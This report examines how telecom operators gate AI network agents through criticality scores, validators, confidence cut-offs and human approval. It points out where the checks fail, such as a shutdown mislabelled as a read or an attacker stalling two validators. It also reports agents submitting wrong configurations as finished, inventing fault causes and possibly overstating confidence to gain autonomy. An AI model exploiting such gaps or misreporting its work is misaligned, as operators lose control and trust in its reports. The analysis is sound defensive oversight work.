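# Autonomy thresholds and human approval for AI agents that supervise telecom networks

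## Supervisory agents in a telecom network and the limits placed on them

A mobile network consists of radio equipment, cables and computers that a telecom operator runs as a single service. Each antenna, or group of antennas, covers an area that engineers call a cell. The cells and their base stations form the radio network. The core consists of the computers that check a subscriber's identity, set up calls and data sessions, and pass traffic to the internet and other operators. The transport network connects the radio network to the core through fibre cables and microwave links. These three parts are the network's main domains, and each tends to have its own management software and team of engineers.

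An operator can also divide the shared equipment into network slices, virtual networks that each reserve a share of the capacity for one kind of service, such as emergency calls. Programs called controllers configure the equipment. A controller needs precise instructions, such as a bandwidth value or a queue number, and carries them out by fixed rules. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI based Network Management Agent(NMA)*, point out that controllers cannot diagnose the cause of a failure themselves.

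Large operators run equipment from several suppliers across millions of cells and service settings, and their control room staff receive more alarms each day than they can read, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026). Rule-based automation handles the faults its programmers foresaw. When a fault falls outside the rules or crosses from one domain into another, engineers from several teams still have to piece together what happened.

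### Agents that direct other agents

*Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (August 2026), a report by mobile operators in the NGMN Alliance, an industry association, describes how AI agents might take over network supervision. The alliance defines an AI agent as software that takes in operational data (alarms, tickets, measurements, network maps), reasons over it, makes decisions or recommendations, and performs or triggers actions towards an objective. Agents often use a language model to reason. The alliance expects existing controllers and optimisation programs to remain as tools that agents call.

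A domain agent manages one part of the network, such as the radio network or the core. A supervisory agent, which is also software, assigns work to other agents, weighs their findings and settles conflicts between them. Supervisory agents can also answer to other supervisory agents. For example, a radio agent may supervise several smaller agents within the radio network while answering to a supervisory agent for the whole network.

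The alliance gives fault repair as an example. A cross-domain agent, which is the supervisory agent in this case, interprets a customer's incident ticket and asks the radio agent to investigate. The radio agent passes part of the job to a sub-agent. Sub-agents can query one another directly, and any agent can call a tool or run tests on a digital twin, a simulation of the network. The radio agent then reports a probable cause inside the radio network, but with low confidence, so the supervisory agent asks the core agent to investigate in the same way. The core agent may propose a different cause and remedy.

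The alliance does not name the faults. In an invented example of the conflict, the radio agent diagnoses interference and proposes lowering the power of a neighbouring cell, while the core agent diagnoses an overloaded server and proposes moving subscribers off it. Either repair might be reasonable alone, but making both at once could shift the load twice and would leave the engineers unable to tell which had worked.

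The supervisory agent then correlates the two sets of findings and arbitrates according to policies that the operator has written. The alliance says these policies should cover trade-offs between objectives, the approval of high-risk actions and escalation to engineers. Agents may settle a conflict of limited impact between themselves, but one that crosses domains or carries high risk normally goes to the supervisory agent or the operator's governance process. The workflow contains no formula for making the choice, such as a minimum level of confidence that a diagnosis needs before an agent may act on it.

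Once a remedy is chosen, the domain agents carry it out, running low-risk steps automatically and involving a person in high-risk ones. The supervisory agent gathers the results and verifies that the service has recovered. If the repair requires physical work on equipment, field engineers go out with AI assistants to help them. The process can also start when a domain agent detects a fault it cannot fix and reports it upward before any customer has opened a ticket. Either way, the operator remains accountable for everything the agents do.

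This is what the alliance's members are aiming for. They say that fault management in core networks today mostly follows preset rules and that people still oversee the major decisions. Better diagnosis would not remove every conflict either. In *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) trace conflicts to overlapping scope, since agents that act on the same equipment, resources or objectives can make incompatible decisions.

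### Levels of network autonomy

The industry uses a scale from TM Forum, a trade association of operators and their suppliers, to measure how far a network runs without people. Much of the scale depends on the closed loop, a cycle in which software measures the network, decides on a change, makes it and measures again. The descriptions below condense those in *Autonomous networks*, a TM Forum benchmark report (Webb and Bushaus, 2024).

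| Level | Name | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Software helps with monitoring; people carry out every task that changes with conditions |
| 1 | Assisted | Software runs a specific repetitive subtask that people configured in advance |
| 2 | Partial | Closed loops run for certain units, in certain conditions, under fixed rules |
| 3 | Conditional | Closed loops in certain domains adapt to changes in real time, under programmable policies |
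| 4 | High | Software predicts and decides across domains, in pursuit of service and customer goals |
| 5 | Full | Closed loops cover many services and domains, including partners' domains, over the whole lifecycle |

TM Forum scores five things: awareness of what is happening, analysis of the cause, the decision, its execution, and the intent, which is the goal the other four serve. At Level 4, software handles the first four, but people share in setting the intent, according to Telecoms Tech News.

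Most operators sit between Levels 2 and 3. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks, says TM Forum* (2026) summarises a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, in which 21% of respondents placed their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. Accenture, a consultancy, gave a much lower estimate, with 79% of operators still at Level 0 or 1. TM Forum found that 81% of operators aim to reach Level 4 or above by 2030, while Accenture found that only 22% expect to reach it by then. Part of the gap must come from the difference between an aim and an expectation, but the measurement is also imprecise. TM Forum found its own evaluation tool too subjective and too high-level, and is revising it.

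Announcements of Level 4 are nonetheless common and easy to misread. TM Forum certifies individual scenarios, each covering one kind of operation in one domain, not whole networks. TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports 53 such certifications across 20 operators, up from 15 across six. One, held by NBN Co in Australia, covers a single service on its fixed wireless network, where an agent counters a weather condition that bends radio signals. The agent works without human intervention "in the standard operational flow", which excludes anything unusual. Digital Nasional Berhad, which runs a 5G network in Malaysia, gained certification for three of the five categories of radio fault that TM Forum assesses. The company told Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026) that those three make up 98% of its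 daily incidents. Its system still includes human supervision.

Some in the industry think that certificates this narrow use the term too loosely. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today*, a representative of Blue Planet, a software supplier, objects that automating one function is not enough for Level 4, which requires automation across several layers. Operators that track an overall figure set themselves slower targets. Telefónica finished 2025 with 12 uses of automation at Level 4, but Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks* (2026) gives its goals as an average level of 3.75 in 2028 and Level 4 by 2030.

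### People in the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, an agent's action waits until a person approves it, whereas with a human on the loop, the action goes ahead while a person watches and can stop it. If nobody responds, the network stays as it was in the first case, but the change stands in the second.

Zhao and colleagues match these arrangements to TM Forum's scale, with people in the loop at Level 3, on the loop at Level 4 and out of it at Level 5. This summary is useful but too simple. At Level 3, as they describe it, people write the rules and monitor while software executes and reports exceptions, which is much looser than approving each action. They also want people to keep approving critical configuration changes after agents are introduced. In the NGMN Alliance's Level 4 example of fault repair, a high-risk step may still wait for a person's approval. Among 50 operators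 that the research firm TeckNexus follows, none has removed the human reviewer from exception handling. A network at Level 4 can therefore have people in the loop for some actions and on the loop for others.

### The network's level, the agent's mode and the action's threshold

Discussions of autonomy often confuse three settings. The autonomy level grades how autonomously a network operates in one scenario. An agent's mode determines whether it may generally only advise, act under supervision, or act alone. An autonomy threshold applies to a single proposed action, which needs a further check or a person's approval if it exceeds the threshold.

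*Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026) uses "autonomy level" for an agent's mode, graded as advisory, supervised or autonomous, but also cites TM Forum's Levels 0 to 5, which makes the term confusing. The design still keeps the two separate. The agent's mode is one of several inputs to a criticality score, which measures how much is at stake in an action, and the operator sets the cut-offs on that score.

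His main example shows why the mode alone cannot determine which commands need human approval. An energy-saving agent, whose job is to switch off underused cells, correctly finds that a cell has no traffic and issues the command to switch it off. But this cell is the only one in the area that carries the emergency slice. Even an operator with good reason to run the agent in autonomous mode and a Level 4 certificate for energy saving would want this command stopped. Putting the agent back into supervised mode would catch it, but would also send hundreds of harmless shutdowns to an engineer.

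The settings affect one another. The NGMN Alliance suggests that operators first run a Level 4-capable system in supervised mode, which in effect makes it a Level 3 system, and relax the supervision as their trust grows. Changing the mode or level still does not determine which individual actions a person must see.

### The standing of the documents

Most of the published material on these limits is not binding. The NGMN Alliance does not write standards, and its report carries a warning against designing products from it. The report is good evidence of what operators want but weaker evidence of what works. TM Forum's scale is widely accepted, but TM Forum also awards the certificates and promotes the programme they belong to. Sharma, who works for the equipment maker Ericsson, offers a proposal under his own name and assesses it by comparing its design with known attacks and with regulation.

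Several other sources are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols. A draft lapses after six months unless its authors renew it, and the IETF asks readers to cite drafts only as work in progress. The February version of the draft by Zhao and colleagues was due to lapse on 31 August 2026. The IETF's tracker lists *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) as an individual submission with no publication stream and with consensus "unknown". Many of the drafts' authors work for network equipment makers, including Huawei, Cisco and ZTE. They know the equipment well, but their employers stand to profit from selling the agents.

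### From an agent's output to a change in the network

Despite their differences, these authors repeatedly identify the same weak point, the step where a model's output becomes a change in the network. In Sharma's account, the model analyses network data and produces an output, such as an instruction to reduce a cell's transmit power by 3 decibels. A management program translates the output into a configuration change or a control message, which the equipment applies to live traffic. He argues that no standard includes a check on the output before the program translates it.

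Standards provide some controls before and after that point. 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, provides for testing a model in an emulated environment before deployment. After deployment, the standard control Sharma finds is a switch that turns off the model's entire decision-making function, so operators can't use it to stop one bad output without also stopping the good ones. The O-RAN Alliance, which specifies open interfaces for radio networks, rates tampering with a model's output as a high-impact threat and recommends monitoring. Sharma objects that it doesn't specify what operators should monitor or what they should do when they find an unsafe output.

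Hong, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *Motivations and Problem Statement of Agentic AI for network management*, also argue that existing automation tools have no layer that can judge the meaning of an agent's command and intercept it before it reaches live equipment. A language model selects a tool and its settings by statistical likelihood, but the network executes whatever it receives, so one mistyped address prefix can cause a failure across the whole network. Wu (2026), in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, asks for the means to observe, constrain, correct and terminate an agent at any point, not only to check its commands beforehand.

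Sharma reports only that a standard is missing. Operators and suppliers can still build their own checks, as the human supervision in Malaysia suggests. Hong and colleagues make the broader claim that the existing tools lack such a layer. Controllers do validate the instructions they receive, and Zhao and colleagues rely on them to continue. This validation can catch a malformed instruction or a forbidden value, but it could easily let through the command to switch off the idle cell, which refers to a real cell, makes a permitted change and fits the traffic figures. The area would then immediately lose its emergency coverage.

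## Scoring an action to decide how it must be checked

Sharma proposes placing a layer he calls Guard Rail Validation between an agent's output and the live network. It holds each command until the command passes a check, and the strictness of the check depends on the criticality score.

The management system can capture the agents' outputs itself, which requires no change to the agents, or an agent can submit each output for validation before releasing it. Commands that only read data, such as a query for a traffic counter, always count as low risk and run immediately.

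### Six scores and one sum

For any command that would change the network, the system scores the action on six dimensions, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

S = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅ + w₆d₆

Here d is the score on a dimension and w is its weight. The table gives Sharma's default weights, which an operator can change.

| Dimension | Scores | Weight | Most it can add |
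|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1 one element; 2 several elements; 3 a slice; 4 the whole network | 1.0 | 4 |
| Type of action | 0 read; 1 change a setting; 2 activate; 3 deactivate; 4 shut down | 1.0 | 4 |
| Service | 1 sensors and meters; 2 ordinary mobile broadband; 3 services that need very short delays and high reliability; 4 emergency | 1.5 | 6 |
| Agent's mode | 0 advisory; 1 supervised; 2 autonomous | 1.0 | 2 |
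| Reversibility | 0 immediate; 1 delayed; 2 irreversible | 1.0 | 2 |
| Recent pattern | 0 normal; 1 frequent; 2 oscillating or burst | 1.5 | 3 |

The maximum score is 21. If a cell serves several kinds of slice, the system uses the one with the highest score. In a network without slices, every service counts as ordinary broadband.

The last dimension exists because commands that are harmless individually can do damage together. The system records recent outputs and checks them for patterns. A pattern is frequent when one agent changes the same setting on the same equipment more often than the operator allows, and oscillating when a command reverses a recent one. A burst occurs when more than a set number of different agents act on the same target within a short period, but operators can exempt planned, coordinated work.

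Sharma's algorithm checks for reversals only within a single agent's commands. If one agent kept raising a cell's power and another kept lowering it, neither would score for oscillation, and the burst rule would catch them only if the operator had set that rule's limit very low.

### Why the system classifies the action

Because read commands skip the checks, an agent could avoid them by labelling a shutdown command as a read. The management system therefore ignores the agent's label. It determines the type of action by looking up the target in the network's data model, which records the attributes a command can change. It also looks up the affected slice, and takes the agent's mode from the operator's settings. This protects against a compromised agent, and should also help with one that isn't compromised, since a language model can mislabel its own command by mistake.

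The same reasoning applies to validators, the separate models or rule sets that judge a proposed action. Only the operator can appoint a validator, and no agent may validate its own output.

The lookup depends on the quality of the operator's records. If the target is unknown, the system treats the command as an ordinary setting change and gives it 1 point for type. A shutdown of unrecorded equipment would therefore get 1 point instead of 4, even though uncertainty about the target should call for more caution.

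### From the sum to a check

| Score | Level | Check before the command runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low | None; the system runs the command and logs it |
| 5–8 | Medium | Comparison with limits that the operator has set |
| 9–12 | High | One independent validator must agree |
| 13 or more | Critical | Two of three validators must agree, or all three for an emergency slice |

Some weights are 1.5, so a sum can include a half point. An action enters a band only when its sum reaches that band's minimum, so a sum of 12.5 stays in the high band.

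At the medium level, the system runs a bounds check. It tests whether the new value lies within a permitted range, such as 0 to 46 dBm for transmit power, and whether settings are changing too fast, such as more than five handover policy changes per minute. It also tests for breaches of hard constraints, such as a minimum number of cells in an area. Sharma names these constraints only at the medium level and doesn't say that actions with higher scores must also satisfy them.

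For a command at the high level, a validator returns one of three verdicts. "Agree" lets the command run, and "disagree" blocks it and notifies the operator with a reason. If the validator returns "uncertain" or fails to respond in time, the operator's policy determines whether the system delays the action, reduces its scope or escalates it to a person. The system sends a command at the critical level to three validators, which judge it independently.

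Almost no actions fall in the log-only band. The smallest change an autonomous agent can make, to one setting on one element that serves only sensors, scores 1 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 5.5 and already requires a bounds check. No score by itself requires human approval, and even a critical action runs without it if enough validators agree. People become involved when validators object, when validators cannot decide and the policy calls for escalation, or when no validator responds. The score therefore determines how thoroughly other software must check an action, which differs from the NGMN Alliance's call for policies on approving high-risk actions.

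### The idle cell with the only emergency coverage

Sharma scores the command to switch off the idle cell. The command affects one element (1 point), deactivates it (3), touches an emergency slice (4 × 1.5 = 6), comes from an autonomous agent (2), takes some time to reverse (1) and fits no suspicious pattern (0). The total is 13, the lowest score in the critical band, and all three validators must agree because the command touches an emergency slice.

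A rule-based validator accepts the command to shut down the cell because the cell has no load. A machine-learning model rejects it because no other cell provides emergency coverage in the area. A constraint checker also rejects it because the shutdown would breach the minimum coverage the operator has promised. The system blocks the command, notifies the operator and logs the decision.

Only the first row of the next table comes from Sharma. The other rows were calculated by applying his default weights to variations on his example and to other commands from an autonomous agent.

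| Command | Sum | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the idle cell with the only emergency coverage | 1 + 3 + 6 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13 | All three validators |
| The same, from an agent in supervised mode | 1 + 3 + 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 12 | One validator |
| The same, for a cell that can restart at once | 1 + 3 + 6 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 12 | One validator |
| The same, in a network without slices | 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10 | One validator |
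| Change a setting across a network without slices, instantly reversible | 4 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 10 | One validator |
| The same network-wide change, but irreversible | 4 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 12 | One validator |
| Lower the power of one broadband cell | 1 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 7 | Bounds check |

If the emergency cell's score fell by one point to 12, a single validator would decide whether to shut it down. If the system chose the validator that looked only at load, the shutdown would go ahead. The unanimity rule for emergency slices wouldn't prevent this, because it applies only in the critical band. A faster restart would be enough to lower the score to 12, but callers would still have no signal while the cell was off. Reducing the weight on service from 1.5 to 1.25 would have the same effect on the score.

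Sharma acknowledges that small changes in the weights can move decisions from one level to another, and he recommends logging the scores without enforcing them while the operator calibrates the system. He also lets operators write separate policies for each kind of slice, with the most specific policy taking precedence. An operator could lower the cut-offs for emergency slices alone. That would solve the problem in a network that has such a slice, but without slices the system would have no record that the cell mattered more than any other.

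The scoring of network-wide changes is more troubling. A command that alters a setting on every element scores 10 on ordinary broadband and needs no person to check it, and even an irreversible version needs only one validator. The mistyped address prefix that Hong and colleagues warn about is a setting change of this kind. It could do great damage before anyone reversed it, and it might cut the connection that engineers would need to reverse it. Because the scores are added together, a mild type of action and easy reversal can offset the widest possible scope. If the change also touched an emergency slice, it would score at least 13 and need all three validators.

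The system may also be too strict with routine work. Sharma expects ordinary energy saving to continue unimpeded, but an autonomous agent's command to switch off an idle broadband cell also scores 10, even in an area with plenty of other coverage. A validator would therefore have to approve every such shutdown. That may be acceptable for a decision that can wait a few seconds, but he gives no figures for the delay.

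### When validators or limits are missing

An operator may lack some of the validators and limits that these checks require, and Sharma's fallback rules for that situation conflict. In the high band, if too few sufficiently different validators are available, the system falls back to a bounds check. If the operator has set no bound for the setting, the command passes that check and the system logs a note. A command with a score of 12 could therefore reach the network without any check of its content.

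Elsewhere in the same paper, Sharma requires the system to escalate high and critical actions and notify the operator when no validators are available. But in his list of limitations, he returns to the weaker rule, which lowers the level of checking when validators are absent. Anyone implementing the design would have to choose between the two rules. Escalation is better, because the weaker rule relaxes the check on the very actions that were scored as dangerous.

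The critical band has a similar flaw. If fewer validators respond than the rule requires, the system falls back to a single validator, but if none responds, it blocks the action and escalates it. If the machine-learning model and the constraint checker both time out while evaluating the emergency cell, the remaining validator, which checks only load, could approve the shutdown despite the score of 13. A partial failure of the validators is therefore more dangerous than a complete one, and an attacker would need to stall only the two that would reject the shutdown.

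Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), in *6G*, propose the opposite default for the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile. Their gate denies an action if a required bound is unknown or exceeded, or if any part of the gate is unavailable. The action then waits for human review, and the denial stands if nobody reviews it in time. They make an exception for emergency measures that the operator has authorised in advance, such as revoking an agent's credentials, because an attacker could otherwise prevent containment by stalling the gate. This default would hold up some valid repairs and give engineers more to review. Soldani and colleagues haven't tested their gate, so the size of that burden is unknown.

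Even a full set of validators offers less protection if they tend to make the same mistakes. Sharma requires validators to differ in at least one of model architecture, training data source, or validation method. Research on language models suggests that this requirement is weak. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This agreement is substantially higher between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually accurate.

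*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. Together, the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. This matches the standard formula for the effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With the same correlation, the formula gives three validators the value of about 2.1 independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate models, including those from different providers.

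Neither study tested validators for telecom networks. Sharma's example combines a rule, a trained model and a constraint checker, which should have less in common than several language models. But the example shows that independence isn't enough. The load validator was right about the load but didn't examine coverage, and the diversity rule doesn't require validators to examine different hazards.

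### Conflicts between validated commands

A command that has passed its check can still conflict with another agent's command. Before running it, the system searches a short queue of pending decisions for one that would push the same setting in the opposite direction or that is incompatible with it, such as activating a cell and deactivating it. The action on the more critical slice takes priority. If the slices are equally critical, the system favors urgent work such as fault recovery, then the agent with the better reliability record, then the command favored by the operator's rules for the application, and finally the command that arrived first. The system defers or blocks the losing command, or escalates it to the operator.

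If an energy-saving agent tries to deactivate a broadband cell just as a repair agent tries to activate it, and the slices have equal priority, the repair goes ahead because it is urgent. This seems sensible, although ranking an agent's record above the operator's rules is odd. Operators can change the conflict rules.

The method detects only direct conflicts over the same setting on the same equipment. It would miss the earlier clash between the radio agent's repair and the core agent's, because the two commands have different targets. Sharma leaves such indirect conflicts, including interference between cells, to future work. For now, a supervisory agent or an engineer would have to notice them.

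He also reports no empirical evaluation of the framework, such as measurements of how long the checks take, how real commands would be distributed across the four bands or how often the system would block a valid action. He matches each known attack with a feature meant to counter it, such as burst detection against several compromised agents that target the same cell, but does not show that these features work. Sharma describes the framework as a practical way to reduce risk and says it does not formally guarantee safety.

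### Confidence, fixed lists and predicted impact

Other designs use the agent's confidence, a list of permitted actions or the predicted effect on the network to decide whether an action needs a closer check. The idle emergency cell is a useful test case for each method.

*Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) gives an example of using confidence to decide how an action must be checked, though for car chargers. Above 0.90, the agent repairs a fault without telling anyone. Between 0.85 and 0.90 it acts and notifies the operator, between 0.70 and 0.85 it waits for a person to confirm, and below 0.70 it hands the fault over. The system uses 2,000 labelled pairs of actions and outcomes to learn how to calculate confidence. The NGMN Alliance wants agents in telecom networks to share their confidence levels, evidence and risk assessments.

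Checking the agent's confidence would probably not stop the shutdown. The energy-saving agent is right that the cell has no traffic, so it would likely report high confidence unless its training data included cases of lost emergency coverage. Confidence is more useful for an uncertain diagnosis, as when the alliance's radio agent finds only a probable cause. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues that truthful reporting stops being the best strategy for a trained agent if reporting high confidence also gives it more autonomy.

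A fixed list of permitted actions limits what an agent can do. Soldani and colleagues describe an energy-saving system on Rakuten Mobile's live network that has only a few such actions. It can turn off half of a 4G cell's transmit paths, and it can lock a 5G cell, which takes it out of service, or unlock it. The system collects data every 15 minutes, forecasts demand and decides what to do with each cell. If performance indicators deteriorate, it reverses the change, and repeated failures generate a ticket for engineers. TM Forum assessed part of this scenario at Level 4. The operator estimates that the system saves about 20% of the radio network's energy, but no independent measurement confirms this.

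Such a list can, for example, prevent an energy-saving agent from rewriting routing tables. But a list that permits locking 5G cells would also permit locking a cell that provides an area's only emergency coverage, unless the operator had excluded it. Reversing the change afterwards might not help either, because locking an idle cell degrades no traffic and so might not reveal the problem.

A list of forbidden actions is more promising. A simple validator could enforce Sharma's suggested rule never to deactivate the last cell that serves an emergency slice. If the system checked every command against this rule, it would block the shutdown regardless of score. But the operator must have foreseen the danger and must always know which cell is the last. Lists also can't prevent harm from a sequence of permitted actions, a risk that Soldani and colleagues acknowledge in their own design.

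A system that scores repairs by their predicted impact doesn't need a separate rule for each danger. The system in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) estimates which services and customers would suffer if a repair went wrong. It also checks whether enough redundant equipment remains and whether other work in progress could make matters worse. If the predicted impact exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the repair and escalates it to a person. *Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (2026) outlines a similar design that uses a digital twin to save energy. It would put a cell to sleep only if coverage, capacity and delay all stayed within their limits. The tutorial reports no measured savings for this design.

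This approach should catch the shutdown, as long as the prediction includes coverage. A system that counted only currently connected customers would predict no impact because the cell is idle, but the shutdown could endanger someone who later needs to make an emergency call. Checking for redundancy would avoid this mistake by showing that no other cell could take over.

A twin also takes time to run and can be wrong. *From RAN Control to Agentic Intelligence* (2026) filters actions in a quick simulation, then tries the few most promising ones in a fuller replica of the radio network. Its evaluation finds the delay acceptable for slower control decisions. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) warns that a twin can drift out of step with the real network and make inaccurate predictions. If the twin still showed a neighbouring cell as working an hour after it had failed, it would wrongly predict that the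 shutdown was safe. Soldani and colleagues therefore require the twin's map of the network to match the real one exactly and set a maximum age for its data, though they have not yet chosen the value. In *Aether* (2026), agents test changes on a twin, but a person gives the final approval.

An operator can combine several of these triggers. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes a gate with its own risk score for a change Δ:

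Risk(Δ) = α · Blast(Δ) + β · Novelty(Δ) + γ · (1 − Coverage(Δ))

Blast is the change's potential impact, and novelty is its distance from patterns known to be safe. Coverage means test coverage, or how thoroughly the tests exercise the parts of the network that the change affects. Unlike Sharma's score, which treats the first command of its kind as normal, this one rises when a change is unfamiliar.

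Sharma's design uses the score to select the check, but this gate requires a change to comply with the operator's policies, pass verification and stay below the risk threshold. Switching off one idle cell is a small and familiar change, so its risk score would probably be low. A policy protecting the last emergency cell would still block the change if it affected that cell. The formula doesn't specify values for α, β and γ, so the operator would still have to decide how much weight to give an unfamiliar change compared with a far-reaching one.

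## Setting the thresholds

Sharma gives default cut-offs but no method for choosing others, and none of the defaults requires a person's approval. An operator that wants a threshold for human approval has to weigh the harm that review would prevent against the burden of reviewing.

### When review is worth its cost

Suppose an action has a chance p of being harmful, and the harm would cost the operator an amount L. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. A reviewer who catches a share d of harmful actions saves p × L × d on average, but review costs c, which includes the reviewer's time and the delay. The operator should send the action to a person when the saving exceeds the cost:

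p × L × d > c

In this invented example, an action has a 0.5% chance of being harmful (p), a harmful action costs €20,000 (L), and reviewers catch 60% of harmful actions (d). Review then saves an average of €60 per action, so it is worthwhile if it costs €15. If the agent is more reliable and p is 0.05%, review saves only €6 and isn't worthwhile. If p stays at 0.5% but reviewers catch only 10% of harmful actions, the saving falls to €10, which is also less than the cost of review. The action is still just as dangerous in that case, so the operator would need better reviewers or a stronger automatic check. The operator should also measure how many errors its reviewers catch before relying on any value of d.

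The same rule gives the highest chance of harm that an operator should accept without review, which is c / (L × d). This is 0.125% for a €20,000 loss and 0.00125% for a €2 million loss, so a single confidence cut-off for every action makes little sense. The car-charging agent described earlier repairs faults alone when its confidence exceeds 0.90. If one in ten such repairs were harmful, skipping review would be justified only if a mistake cost less than €250. That cut-off could be reasonable for a charger, but a mistake on a mobile cell could easily cost more than €250.

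Delay can cost more than the reviewer's wages. If an outage costs €100 a minute, waiting six minutes for approval adds €600 to c, far more than the €60 that review saves. Delaying an energy-saving command by six minutes wastes only a little electricity. Reviewers also reject some good actions, and c should include the cost of those rejections.

### Actions that need a fixed rule

The rule works best for losses that are small and frequent enough to average out. Suppose a command has one chance in a million of cutting off emergency calls across a city, and the operator values the loss at €10 million. With d = 0.6, review saves €6 on average, so the rule would let the command run without it. But a single failure could kill people, and the operator would have to answer for that failure however small the average loss was. The €10 million is also a guess, because the loss has no market price. If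 the operator has a duty to carry emergency calls, it can't excuse a breach by showing that review would have cost more than it saved on average.

The operator may not know p at all for a new kind of action. In the first example, a guess ten times too low would reverse the decision.

Such actions need a fixed rule that applies whatever the estimated risk. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) distinguish hard rules from soft ones. Breaking a hard rule always blocks the action or sends it to a person, while breaking a soft rule only produces a warning, which the system weighs with other information. For example, they would always block an agent from reading security keys but only flag a trade in a volatile stock. Their framework is for office software in general, and they haven't tested it in operation.

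In a telecom network, hard rules should forbid an agent from switching off the last cell that serves an emergency slice or cutting engineers' access to the equipment. A soft rule could cover unusually large changes in a cell's power. Cheng and colleagues let a language model help judge some hard rules, but checking the coverage records would be safer for the emergency cell rule.

### How often language models make mistakes in telecom tasks

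For actions without a fixed rule, the operator needs an estimate of p. Recent tests suggest that it is often much higher than 0.5%.

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 234 tasks that senior telecom engineers wrote from real maintenance cases. The agents chose diagnostic commands, and the test system replayed the outputs of real devices. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, correctly diagnosed 47.6% of 126 faults, compared with 17% to 35% for the other three agents and 81% for human experts. The best agent did much better at tracing the path traffic takes through a network, scoring 88% to the experts' 96%.

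The scoring was strict, since an agent had to identify every faulty device and component along with the cause. But the best agent was also much less accurate without direct evidence, which would matter in practice. Its accuracy was 37% on 19 faults where the most direct diagnostic command was unavailable, compared with 74% when the testers made direct evidence available.

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had agents change the settings of small emulated networks, then ran hidden tests to check whether the networks behaved as intended. It tested four models on 480 tasks, each with its reasoning mode on and off. The weakest setup passed every test on 4.6% of the tasks, and the strongest did so on 85.2%.

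Many of the failed runs hit the limit of 20 turns, which a control room would notice. It is more dangerous when the agent submits a wrong configuration as finished, which happened in 3.3% of the strongest setup's runs and 46% of the runs in the worst case. In one run, an agent replaced the addresses in its instructions with a consistent scheme of its own, which might well have passed a check of permitted values.

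If p were 3.3%, and d and c were the same as in the first example, review would be worth its cost whenever a mistake cost more than about €760. This is only a rough guide, because a failed test doesn't always mean harm to customers, and production networks are larger and mix equipment from several suppliers.

The chance of a mistake also depends on what people tell the agent. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) gave three agents tickets that reported faults in healthy emulated networks. The agents wrongly reported a fault in 11% to 24% of the runs that produced an answer, with an average of 17% across the three. That average rose to 47% when the tickets were vague and contained no device names or addresses. The agents often disproved the customer's complaint but kept searching until they found a harmless condition to blame.

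When the fault was real and the ticket accurate, another language model gave the same agents a score of 0.93 out of 1. This is far better than the results in *CTBench*, although the two scores measure different things. An operator therefore has to measure p on its own network rather than take it from a published benchmark. It could also set a stricter threshold for repairs that begin with a vague ticket.

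### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

An agent's own confidence can be a poor estimate of p, because a model that claims 99% confidence may be wrong more than once in a hundred times. *Enhancing Confidence Estimation in Telco LLMs via Twin-Pass CoT-Ensembling* (Saenko, Gajjar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. The models answered multiple-choice questions about telecom standards and software and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They gave almost every answer a 4 or 5, whether it was right or wrong.

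The researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For the largest model, it was about 0.25 on each of three sets of questions. The model was right about 75% of the time, so a model that reported 100% confidence in every answer would have had almost the same error. The largest model's confidence ratings therefore gave an operator almost no help in finding the wrong answers. The paper also reports an error of 0.80 for the smallest model on one set, but this figure is doubtful. That model was right 69% of the time, so even 100% confidence in every answer would have produced an error of only 0.31.

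Saenko and colleagues then had each model assess its own reasoning in several separate passes and averaged the ratings. This reduced the largest model's calibration error to between 0.17 and 0.21. They suggest that answers with an average rating of at least 4.5 can skip human review, but the largest model was right on only 78% of those answers, compared with 74% overall. An error rate of 22% is far too high for most changes to a live network.

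Gemma 3 is a family of fairly small models, and exam questions differ from repairs. Tests on general knowledge gave somewhat better results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models, especially those trained to reason, were right more often when they claimed more confidence, but that their confidence varied too little with the difficulty of the question. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that calibration improved when the researchers presented a model's answer as the user's. An operator could therefore ask the agent to rate its confidence in a separate step, without identifying the proposal as its own.

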